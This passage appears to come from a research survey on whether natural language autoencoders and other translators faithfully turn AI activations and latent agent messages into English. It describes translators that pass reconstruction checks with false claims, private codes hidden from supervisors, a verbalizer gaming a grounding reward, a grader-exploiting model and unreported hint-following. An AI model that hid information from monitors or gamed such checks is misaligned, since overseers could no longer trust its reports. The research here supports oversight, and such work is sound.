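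Bazzani and Mossing provide a baseline for these scores. They trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the text the model was reading, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. They used a different model from Anthropic's, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that a translator could get much of a typical score by quoting the most recent words, without revealing anything about what the model was doing with them.

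FVE is also a poor way to compare translators for different models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' five tests of how informative the descriptions were.

### Evidence that the text carries meaning

In those five tests, the researchers know something that the activation should contain. In one that Bazzani and Mossing describe, a model reads about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with one option marked by a symbol. The symbol always marks the right answer in some transcripts and always marks a wrong answer in others, and the description has to reveal which. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, although nothing in the training rewarded correct answers. Some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83% to 86% on a classification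 task. The researchers note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results are most useful for comparing stages of training.

The researchers also checked whether the reconstructor relied on something other than the ordinary meaning of the text. A verbalizer could, for example, encode information in the order of its points or its choice of synonyms. To test this, they altered the descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French each caused only a small drop, which did not grow as training went on. Shortening a description to two or three sentences, or rewriting it to remove contradictions, caused a much larger drop, but this is less worrying because both changes remove information that the reconstructor could legitimately use.

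This is good evidence that most of the recoverable information doesn't depend on the exact wording. It is much weaker evidence that the claims are true, because a paraphrase normally preserves false claims as well as true ones. If a description mentions a white jacket that was never in the text, the French version will mention it too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text remained common throughout training.

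### Changing a claim in the description

The edits described earlier, from "rabbit" to "mouse" and from "reward" to "penalty", go further than paraphrasing because they change what the description claims. In both experiments, the researchers added a multiple of this difference to the model's real activation:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

In the couplet, they scaled Δ to a chosen fraction of the real activation's length and added it at the line break before the second line. "Rabbit" disappeared from the rhyme at fractions of 0.5 and above, although the edit succeeded only about half the time. One of the stranger endings was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

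In the experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty", the researchers averaged Δ over five descriptions of the activation at the end of the reward formula, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. The model always answered with a number, so general disruption probably did not cause the increase in odd numbers. However, Opus 4.6's original preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

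Editing a description can reveal swapped meanings that a reconstruction score misses. For example, the relabelled pair wrote "refuse" when a model was about to comply, without any loss of score. Changing "refuse" to "comply" in its description would move the rebuilt number from 0.9 to −0.9, which would push the model towards refusing. A person who read "comply" in its ordinary sense would expect the opposite effect, and so would discover the swap.

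But a successful edit doesn't establish that the original description was true, because Δ is computed from the two descriptions and not from the activation. Even if the verbalizer's description of the plan about the rabbit had been false, replacing the rabbit with a mouse could have produced the same vector and perhaps the same rhyme. A useful control would be to add a claim about a rabbit to the description of an activation where nothing suggests one, and then make the same edit. If that changed the rhyme just as often, the experiment would mainly show that the reconstructor can convert the word "mouse" into a suitable vector. Comparing the edit with a random vector, as the researchers did in the experiment with numbers, doesn't rule this out.

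### What the objective leaves out

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected that a pair might score well with useless text in two ways, because the objective rewards only reconstruction. The verbalizer might write gibberish that the reconstructor has learned to decode, which happened in some early runs without the warm start. It might also copy out the text the model was reading. Descriptions do sometimes quote whole sentences, but their length limit prevents the verbalizer from copying everything, since the original texts are longer. The quality of the writing also declined steadily during training.

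More training can make descriptions less useful even as reconstruction improves. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's evaluations improved greatly over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at indicating how the model had solved a mathematics problem and when a piece of prose was written. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced this information with details that helped the reconstructor more. A developer who stopped training only when the FVE stopped rising could therefore get a worse tool for supervision.

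The objective also leaves out any information in a vector's length. The researchers scale every activation to the same length before training, and Denamganaï notes that the comparison depends only on direction. If agents used vector length to signal urgency, for example, even a perfect score would be no evidence that the English preserved the urgency.

At an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction leaves out 30% of the variation between activations. Some of that may be noise that doesn't affect the model, but it could also include something decisive, like the instruction to stop in the earlier two-number message. FVE can also stay high when the translator misses rare content. Suppose one activation in 100 represents a warning, and all activations are equally far from the average. If the translator missed every warning, and the reconstructor returned only the average for them, FVE would fall by just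 0.01.

Some loss is probably unavoidable. Liu estimates that one token holds about 15 bits of information and one hidden state about 40,000. By that estimate, a 500-token description could hold at most 7,500 bits. The 40,000-bit figure seems to be the storage space a vector takes up, and a model may use only a small part of it. Wenzel, in *Latent Communication Between Language Model Agents*, still reports that agents lose information when they communicate in text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some of its information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior trained into it.

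A good score at one layer also provides no assurance about other layers. In a model trained to exploit an automated grader's flaws, an NLA near the middle of the model described those flaws as flaws. An NLA two-thirds of the way through described individual habits the training had produced, but not the motive that connected them.

### Using the method on messages between agents

No published experiment seems to have used an NLA to translate a latent message that one agent sent to another. Such an experiment would have to translate much more than a single activation. In *StateBridge* (2026), for example, a message can consist of the last 64 hidden states from the sender's final layer. Describing each one separately in 500 tokens would produce 32,000 tokens of English, for a message that the sender could have written in 64 tokens. According to *KVMARK* (2026), LatentMAS sends even more, since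 it passes on the sender's whole key-value cache.

Bazzani and Mossing tested a method that takes less compute: averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This worked well for information present throughout the stretch. When a model had made up a fact, the descriptions revealed this more often when the average covered more of the made-up passage. But when a model was keeping a word secret, the word showed up mainly at the start of its reply, and averaging over more text made it harder to recover. Averaging over a message between agents could obscure a single instruction to stop in the same way.

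An agent may also have had extra training that changed its activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained for one model also works on lightly retrained copies, with little loss of FVE. Agents trained extensively to exchange latent messages could differ more from the original model, so the reconstructor would need to be tested on their actual messages.

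An experimenter could also give the receiver the unedited rebuilt message and compare how the receiver acts on it with how it acts on the original. If the actions change, the missing variance must have contained something the receiver used. If they stay the same, the loss was harmless for that task, although the English could still contain false claims that the reconstructor ignored or corrected.

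## False translations that pass the round trip, and how to catch them

Several experiments published in 2026 show that a reconstructor can rebuild an activation well from a description that is mostly false. These experiments all concern activations inside a single model, but a translator of latent messages trained the same way would probably have the same weakness.

### Starting from false descriptions

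Zhang and Turner (2026) tested how much a finished NLA depends on the quality of the summaries Claude writes for its warm start. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. For one of them, they told Claude to identify the important features of each text and then write something related but entirely false.

One text advertised a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude wrote that arpilleras came from Portuguese fishing villages, that the text had already listed four required materials, and that "wheat" ended a digression about Japanese pottery. All of this was false except that the text ended with "wheat". Claude nearly always quoted the ending correctly, despite its instructions.

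Zhang and Turner ran both trained NLAs on 1,000 new texts. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored each claim against the text from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is true of the text, because it might still misdescribe what the model was computing.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
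| FVE after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after full training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start eventually reconstructed almost as well as the normal NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training also made the normal NLA less accurate, cutting its plausible claims by almost two thirds. Denamganaï cites the experiment as evidence that training for reconstruction does not by itself produce descriptions a reader can accept without checking.

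Zhang and Turner offer two explanations. The first is that the reconstructor may need only a few true words. The last paragraph of a typical description concerns the final token, and deleting it ruins the reconstruction, while deleting the other paragraphs has hardly any effect. An NLA they trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions reached an FVE of 0.67. This agrees with Bazzani and Mossing's result that the last 12 tokens of the text alone give an FVE of 0.64.

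The false claims may also carry information. Claude's inventions about a fitness article probably differ in a regular way from its inventions about a court case, and a reconstructor could learn the pattern. Zhang and Turner compare this to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's favourite animal by training on numbers the other model wrote. The 0.67 result suggests that accurate endings could account for most of the score, but doesn't rule out that the false claims contribute too.

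Training does remove some planted content. In another experiment, Zhang and Turner ended every one of Claude's descriptions with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, for example by comparing a list of shops to Carthage's merchant networks. Only 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 steps, and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, two of 1,000 descriptions still mentioned Carthage, but neither expressed any affection for it.

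The 150-token limit on descriptions should discourage biases that have nothing to do with the activation, because a sentence that is the same for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the text can survive if it helps the reconstructor.

The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration. Larger NLAs make fewer false claims, so the extreme figures may not apply to them.

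### How often the claims are false, and which to trust

According to Zhang and Turner, the text supported 64% of the claims about themes in the descriptions from Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, 28% of the claims about named entities and 24% of the claims about details. This NLA's FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either of their own NLAs, so a higher FVE again went with less accurate descriptions.

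False claims usually have some connection to the text. For example, a claim might name the wrong king from the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract and judge the claims, but it sometimes put a claim in the wrong category.

Researchers ran the NLA on the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a text and counted how often the claims made at the final token had also appeared at earlier ones. Recurring claims were more likely to be true, so repetition is a useful sign of accuracy. However, the verbalizer could also repeat a mistake, because it describes all ten activations and neighbouring activations have much in common.

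The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the reconstruction error. On average, deleting a true claim increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a related false claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The pattern was noisy in individual texts, so the researchers consider the reconstructor only a weak check on a single claim.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of each NLA's claims contradicted the source text or had no support in it. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave several other names, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

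Lek and colleagues also trained NLAs for three open models with the standard method. The share of unsupported claims and the number of writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for the Claude models. The studies used different models and judges, so it is unclear which result is more typical. However, none of these studies found that normal training made the claims more accurate.

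### Flipping one claim at a time

Dingeto tested directly whether the reconstruction depends on the content of each claim, using Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary web text. A language model replaced one specific claim in a description with a false one and left the rest unchanged. The reconstructor then rebuilt the activation from each version.

Dingeto scores a reconstruction by its cosine similarity to the original, c, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The score is then rescaled using c₀, the average similarity between a reconstruction and an unrelated activation:

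r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than a mismatch. The unedited descriptions averaged 0.84. Dingeto counts a claim as grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold. Of 1,517 claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, adding candidate topics to the description and ranking them by score recovered the right one only 28% of the time. The audit also doesn't show that the other 98% of claims were false, since a claim can be true and still make no difference to the rebuilt vector.

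Broader changes to the descriptions show what the reconstructor does use:

| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask the content words | 4% |

The reconstructor needs the words that convey the general subject, but not most of the specific facts. Many of those facts seem to be missing from the activation, so the verbalizer can only guess them. After correction for guessing, the probes' accuracy was about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the gist.

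Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for writing grounded text. The reward went up, but the claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. The verbalizer had learned to raise the reward by merging and rearranging sentences.

### False words that work as a code

Dingeto trained small models on stories made from a template, so that the facts in each story were known. Each story has a randomly chosen character, place, object, activity and ending. The NLA reads an activation taken after the story has mentioned the character, place and object but before it mentions the activity and ending.

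In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and will later juggle and find a bead. The description had Mia at a market with a mirror, and then painting and finding a shell. It scored 0.94. Changing each word had these effects:

| Word in the description | True word | Fall in score when the word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
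| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The reconstructor depended on three false words and hardly at all on the true one. These false words are private codes. "Paint" is a clear case. The story had not yet reached the activity when the NLA read the activation, so the activation could not contain that fact, and the word must have carried some other information to the reconstructor.

Codes appeared in all five standard training runs, three with this template and two with a story about a marketplace. In the affected parts of the story, the share of words the reconstructor relied on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of words that were true.

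A second reconstructor, trained without seeing any output from the first pair, can expose such a code. Suppose "market" has become the pair's signal for a forest. The original reconstructor rebuilds a forest story from it, and changing "market" to "harbour" destroys the signal. Both words point the new reconstructor to the wrong place, because it never learned the signal, so swapping them makes little difference to its reconstruction.

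Dingeto found this pattern. In the parts of the story that carried codes, the original reconstructors relied on 53% to 89% of the words and the independent ones on only 8% to 23%. The independent reconstructors still relied on true claims, and that reliance should have fallen too if they had simply been worse at the task. A reconstructor trained on descriptions with different sentence structures and a different order of facts gave nearly the same results.

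The control requires the two reconstructors to be independent. If both learned from the same false descriptions in a warm start, as in Zhang and Turner's experiment, they could share a misleading convention that the comparison would miss.

Denamganaï looked for private conventions in the released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B by swapping their reconstructors. Gemma's reconstructor cannot rebuild a Qwen activation because the two models have different activations, so the test used the same reconstructor to convert a Qwen description and several short accounts of the conversation into vectors. One account was true, and the others contained one or two false claims. The test checked whether the true account's vector was closest to the description's.

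On Qwen's descriptions, Qwen's reconstructor did no better than Gemma's (a difference of −0.3 percentage points on a scale where 100 is perfect, 95% confidence interval −7.4 to 6.8). On Gemma's descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did 12.2 points better than Qwen's (interval 4.5 to 19.9), which suggests that Gemma's descriptions follow a convention that its own reconstructor has learned and Qwen's has not. This advantage reversed when a model paraphrased the true accounts, and Denamganaï could not explain why. Both NLAs were poor at separating true accounts from false ones with either reconstructor, so private conventions are not the main reason for their failure.

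### Identifying a state and describing it

Even without a private code, a description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstructor only needs text that identifies the activation, just as police can find a suspect from a witness's description of his shirt even if the witness doesn't know what he did.

They illustrate this with an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but only the first phrase shows how the model got from the question to its answer. A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would give both phrases the same score. The original researchers tested their explanation in a way that could have proved it wrong. They replaced the model's internal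 representation of Texas with one of California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Messages between agents have the same problem. Suppose a sender warns that the north bridge is closed, and the translation reads "The north bridge is open." That might be enough to pick out the message among thousands about other subjects. A reconstructor trained on such messages could also supply the usual warning. The translation would score well, but a human reader who relied on it would go to a closed bridge.

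Šekrst and Geld interpret Anthropic's deletion experiment the same way. All the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment didn't test any claim about what the model was doing with it. They also point out that related false claims helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Both kinds would count as errors if the score measured truth, but the related claims would score higher if it rewarded closeness to the right subject.

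Anthropic's edits from "reward" to "penalty" and from "rabbit" to "mouse" changed what Claude Opus 4.6 wrote. Words about a state's role can therefore affect the reconstruction, which seems to count against their argument.

Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the score would be the same for any other word that moved the vector to the same place. The evidence about the state's role came from changing the model's activation and watching its behaviour, and the reconstruction score includes no such test. They seem right about the score, but the edits do show that an NLA can supply a claim and a way to test it.

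They propose such a test themselves. An experimenter edits a claim about what the state does and compares the reconstructions from before and after the edit. If they are the same, the score doesn't support the claim, and the experimenter marks it as unverified. If they differ, the experimenter adds the difference to the model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies. Even if it does, the experimenter still needs the control suggested earlier for the rabbit edit, which is to make the same edit where the original claim has no basis.

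Šekrst and Geld also recommend that reports separate claims that identify a state from claims about its purpose, and give the error rate for checkable claims. Claims about purpose may well have a higher error rate, since nothing in the text can be used to correct them.

### Making the source easier to read

Dingeto's remedy changes the model whose activations need translating. The method is called RECAP, for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors". A developer first chooses the content that should stay readable, such as the place and object in a story. During training, small linear predictors try to read this content from the model's activations, and the model's own weights change to make their task easier:

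total loss = language-modelling loss + w × prediction loss

The weight w sets how much the readable content matters relative to predicting the next word. The predictors learn from the known facts and read the activation directly, so there is no intermediate English text that could carry a code. Dingeto then tests the result with new probes, in case the model and the original predictors have developed a private convention.

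In the story models, new probes recovered the chosen content perfectly in all five runs. New NLAs trained on these models stated it correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared. The models' average error in predicting the next token rose by 0.001 nats.

The results were less complete for Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model. The developer chose 64 common content words, and the task was to tell which had appeared in the last 64 tokens. Of the words the verbalizer named, 44% had appeared, compared with 6% without RECAP. Some false words still affected the reconstruction. A probe that read the activation did much better than the verbalizer. Its AUC for separating the verbalizer's true claims from its false ones was 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. AUC is the chance of ranking a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

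The probe also worked on deliberately deceptive descriptions. Dingeto replaced a true word in each description with whichever false word gave the best reconstruction score. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a random false word would cause, so the score was almost useless for detecting the false word. The RECAP probe still had an AUC of 0.95, while a probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51.

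On Pythia, keeping 64 words readable raised the loss by about 0.010 nats, an increase not distinguishable from zero. Keeping 512 words readable raised it by 0.14 to 0.20 nats. The benefit did not extend to words outside the chosen list, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps when training continued without the predictors. Using the predictors in every tenth step preserved most of the benefit.

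RECAP therefore suits facts that a developer knows in advance are important. For agents that exchange latent messages, one such fact might be whether a message is an instruction to stop, though Dingeto did not test messages. RECAP also shows only that the information is present. Changing the RECAP activations barely altered the model's behaviour, so the model may not have been using the content that the probes could detect.

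### Rewarding more than one best guess

Lek and colleagues leave the source model unchanged and alter the reward for the verbalizer. A standard reconstructor has to return a single vector, so it is best for it to aim at the average of all the activations that fit a description. If μ is that average, and every activation has length 1, the lowest possible expected error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

Two descriptions get the same score if the activations they fit have the same average, even if one description is more informative. Suppose an activation points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The true description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the description.

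Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and asks it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, the word "horizontal" shows that the original was right. The verbalizer's reward adds up how much the description helps at many noise levels, from an almost clean copy to one that is nearly all noise. In this example, the reward for the true description is about 0.69 nats higher than for an uninformative one, which is the information gained by ruling out half the possibilities.

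| Model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Writing defects per description, standard NLA | Writing defects per description, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 1.63 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 1.38 | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 1.50 | 0.75 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the source text, with differences of less than one percentage point. They were slightly worse for predicting the behaviour of Qwen and Apertus, and slightly better for Gemma.

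This is an improvement, but most claims are still unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward also favours text that helps predict the activation, whether or not the source supports it. They relied on automated judges, and differences in how they ran the models make it harder to attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

### An order for the controls

Someone with a trained translator can apply four controls, listed roughly from least to most effort. The description of Mia at the market shows what each would detect.

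**Paraphrasing the translation** tests whether the reconstructor depends on particular words or their order. A model from outside the pair rewords the translation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the original from the new wording. A large fall in the score suggests such a dependence. Denamganaï did this for 60 conversations and measured how far the rebuilt vector moved, as a share of the distance to the vector for an unrelated conversation. The median was 2%, compared with 15% when the words were shuffled. But one paraphrase in 20 moved the vector by more than 25%, and reading the text did not reveal which ones, so individual results are worth checking as well as the average. A paraphrase would probably keep the word "market", so this control could easily miss Mia's false location.

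**Flipping one claim** shows whether the score depends on it. Here, the claims that matter would be "market", "mirror" and "paint". The edits need checking, because one model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often also rewrote surrounding text, which made claims look about seven times more grounded than they were. Masking the words of a claim takes less work and gave nearly the same verdicts. A claim that doesn't affect the score is unverified, but it could still be true.

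**Changing the reconstructor.** A tester can repeat the flips with a reconstructor that has never seen the translator's output, after checking that it responds to claims known to be true. If it does not respond to a claim that the original reconstructor depended on, the claim is probably part of a code. This control would cast doubt on "market", but it would not reveal that Mia was in a forest.

**A probe can check the translation against the source directly.** An experimenter trains a new probe to read the fact in question from activations or latent messages for which the answer is known, then compares its output on the translated message with the translation. For agents, the experimenter can create the training examples by changing the sender's situation and recording what it sends. If the probe outputs "forest" with high confidence where the translation has "market", it contradicts the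 translation without relying on any English text.

A probe can help only where the source contains the fact in a form the probe can read. In the ordinary story models, Dingeto's probes flagged 27 of 733 false claims about the character, place and object, and all 27 flags were correct. The probes' confidence was too low to judge most of the other claims.

The probe needs a control too. Dingeto first tested probes on activations shifted by one row in the dataset, expecting them to fail. The probes scored above chance because neighbouring rows often came from the same document, and a larger shift removed the effect. Probes also lose accuracy if the agents keep training. In Dingeto's models, probe accuracy fell almost to chance within 1,500 further training steps, although the activations still contained the information. A linear conversion from the new activations to the old ones restored accuracy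 without any new labels.

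## Reader tests: can someone reading the translation tell what the agent means or will do?

A reader test scores what someone concludes from the translation alone, so it can detect swapped meanings that a round-trip score cannot.

Some reader tests are much harder than others. Suppose one delivery agent warns another that the north bridge is closed. In the easiest test, the reader guesses which of two situations the sender was in, such as a closed bridge or a flat tyre. Choosing between accounts that differ in one detail, such as which bridge is closed, is harder. Predicting what an agent will do in a new situation is harder still, for example whether it will wait for the bridge to reopen if the parcel isn't urgent.

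### Guessing the sender's situation

In Andreas and colleagues' guessing game, the listener chooses between two situations, so a random guess is right half the time. They based it on the driving game and two simpler games, in which the sender had to indicate one of two colours or one of two bird photographs.

Most of the listeners were not people. When the researchers translated agents' messages into English, the listener was a small model trained on human data to score how well a sentence fits a situation. When they translated people's messages into the agents' code, the listener was a trained agent. The results for the driving game were:

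| Messages the listener received | Simulated person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untranslated, in the listener's own language | 77% | 85% |
| Belief-based translation | 57% | 61% |
| Direct translation | 45% | 45% |
| Random translation | 50% | 50% |

With belief-based translations of the agents' messages, the simulated person did 7 points better than guessing, compared with 27 points for messages people wrote. The translations conveyed only a little about the sender's position. Belief-based translation also did best in both directions on colours and birds. On colours, the simulated person did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with people's descriptions. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better way to describe colours and that the translation preserved it.

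In the swap experiment, direct translation earned almost as much reward as belief-based translation. The translators differed more clearly in the guessing game, where direct translation did no better than chance when the agent had to guess the person's situation.

The simulated person made the same choice as real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% of the time on birds and driving. That is well above the 50% expected by chance, but real people's scores could still differ a lot from the simulated person's. Suppose the 77% also holds for translated driving messages, where the simulated person scored 57%. Real people would score 80% if they were right in every disagreement, and 34% if they were wrong in every one. If disagreements were equally likely whether the simulated person was right or wrong, real people would score about 54%.

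The simulated reader is therefore better suited to comparing translators than to estimating how well people would understand the translations. Even the comparison is imperfect because the translator and the simulated reader learned how people use phrases from the same kind of data. If that data misrepresented how people use a phrase, the translator could misuse it and the simulated reader could misread it in the same way. The simulated reader also ignores word order, so it can't tell "the red car is behind the blue one" from "the blue car is behind the red one".

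### How people fare with agents' own codes

Few studies have asked people to read agents' own messages, with or without a translation. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) had people read them untranslated in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. The researchers showed GPT-4o, a model that accepts pictures as well as text, ten pictures of invented flags and had it describe one so that a receiver could pick it out. It wrote in ordinary English, in a concise code of its own, or in a code meant to be obscure to outsiders. In the obscure code, it described a light-blue flag with yellow ovals in the centre as "Plo Rond Cen".

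Fifteen people then tried to pick the flag without knowing the code. So did four models:

| Reader | Ordinary English | Concise code | Obscure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so people got some information even from the obscure code, perhaps because "Rond" and "Cen" resemble words for "round" and "centre". A GPT-4o receiver with the sender's key to the code was right 98% of the time, so the messages contained nearly everything needed to find the flag. The concise code is not directly comparable with the other two because its descriptions were limited to one word, while theirs could have up to five.

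These scores provide reference points for testing a translator. If people read the obscure messages in translation, a score near 31% would mean the translation added nothing to what they could work out alone, and a score near 85% would mean it was about as useful as an ordinary English description. A translation could still pass with errors in details that none of the other nine flags shared, so the choice of alternatives matters as much as the score.

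### Picking the true account from close false ones

Denamganaï made the alternatives much more similar and used NLA descriptions of activations instead of messages between agents. The activations came from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, processing real conversations between users and chatbots (96 for Qwen and 93 for Gemma).

For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. It then made two line-ups for each account, one mixing it with up to eight false versions that changed one claim, and the other with up to eight that changed two. For example, a false version might replace "trademark" with "copyright". A false version stayed in its line-up only if its new content was absent from the conversation and a model that had read the conversation preferred the true account, whichever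 of the two it saw first.

Readers had to identify the true account using only the NLA's description. A reader's score is the share of false accounts it ranks below the true one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

A reader may be able to beat 0.5 without any evidence, because the false accounts are all edited copies of the true one. To measure this, Denamganaï kept each line-up the same but gave the reader a description from a different conversation. The score under this condition is called the shuffled-evidence floor. The gain is how much of the distance from the floor to a perfect score the right description covers:

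gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

A model judge reading descriptions of Qwen's activations scored 0.615, against a floor of 0.563. It therefore gained 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. Someone who compared the score with 0.5 instead of the floor might credit the descriptions with a gain of 0.115, which is more than twice 0.052.

Readers did much better when the wrong accounts were true accounts of other conversations. For Qwen, the gains from reading the description or the activation were between 58% and 74%, apart from one small model that failed at the task. The general subject is usually enough to tell one conversation from another. It is little help when every account has the same subject:

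| Reader (Qwen's conversations) | Score | Floor | Gain | Gain with the true account reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge reading the conversation | 0.999 | 0.603 | 99.7% | 91.8% |
| Model judge reading the description | 0.615 | 0.563 | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| The NLA's own reconstructor reading the description | 0.526 | 0.424 | 17.8% | 2.0% |
| Probe reading the activation | 0.658 | 0.586 | 17.3% | 4.9% |

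On Gemma's conversations, the judge gained about 25% from the descriptions, only a quarter of what it gained from reading the conversation. Its scores for reading the conversation were near-perfect partly because a similar judge had already removed the false accounts it found convincing.

The last column shows whether readers recognised the claims or just the wording. Denamganaï replaced the true account with a paraphrase and left the false ones alone. The judge's gain hardly changed, but the reconstructor's and the probe's gains became too small to distinguish from zero, apparently because both had been responding to the original wording. Any line-up whose false statements are made by editing a true one needs this control.

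A faithful description can still do poorly on this test, because the activation may no longer contain the detail that separates trademark from copyright. The probe's weak result is consistent with that. A faithful description would then mention only intellectual property in general, and the reader couldn't choose between the two. NLA descriptions tend to name specific details anyway, and most of those details are false. Either way, a supervisor who needed to know which kind of law the user had asked about would learn little from the description.

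Denamganaï ran the same line-ups with two other ways of putting activations into words. The logit lens, which lists the words an activation would make most likely if the model stopped computing there, gave the judge a gain of at most 7%. An activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a gain of 19% on Gemma. Denamganaï asked the oracle only to describe the text, at a layer it had not been trained on, so it might do better with specific questions. All the readers in these tests were models, so the results don't show how well people would do.

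### When the conversation cannot settle the question

Someone who can read the conversation can tell what the user asked about without a translation. Denamganaï's other experiment was about whether a hint caused a model's answer, which the conversation does not show.

Qwen answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, once without a hint and once with each of four kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If Qwen switched to the hinted answer, the correct explanation was that the hint caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï placed the same hint on the answer Qwen had already chosen without a hint, and Qwen kept it. In both cases, the reader sees a hint pointing to a letter and a model about to write that letter. Only the run without the hint, which no reader saw, distinguishes the two cases.

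This design allows a shortcut. The hints that changed Qwen's answer always pointed to wrong answers, whereas the comparison hints pointed to Qwen's own answers, which were usually right. A reader who knew the subject could therefore guess that the hint had changed Qwen's answer whenever that answer was wrong. This rule achieved a gain of 57% without using any information about the model. Denamganaï also computed a score on only the cases where every hint pointed to a wrong answer, which removed the advantage.

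None of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations or the 630 of Gemma's mentioned a hint. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%, with or without the shortcut. Yet a probe could detect from Qwen's activations whether the hint had mattered, with an AUC of 0.73 on the first set of questions and 0.72 on the second. For Gemma, it reached 0.87 and 0.76. On the first set, the probe still reached 0.84 in cases where Qwen's original answer was wrong, so knowing the right answers could not help.

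Here the activation contained the missing information, so it was the translator that left it out. That omission would matter to anyone checking whether a model had improperly followed a hint. Denamganaï took the activations from the moment before the answer, so descriptions from earlier in the text might mention the hint. But a supervisor who read only the description from just before the answer would find an ordinary account of someone answering a question.

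### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers were testing predictions made from explanations of a model's behaviour before they began testing translations of its activations. They call a model simulatable if a person can predict what it will do on new inputs. No one seems to have run such tests with translations of messages between agents, but the designs and problems of the existing tests are relevant there too.

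Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two kinds of test with 32 students. In a forward test, students studied examples of a model's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new inputs. In a counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's decision, then predicted the new decision after a change to the input. The tests used two models, one that predicted whether a movie review was positive and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

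The students made predictions about the same inputs twice, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations never concerned the test inputs, so they couldn't directly reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them, and half of the changes to inputs altered its decision. Students therefore could not succeed by assuming that the model would be right or that it would repeat its earlier decision.

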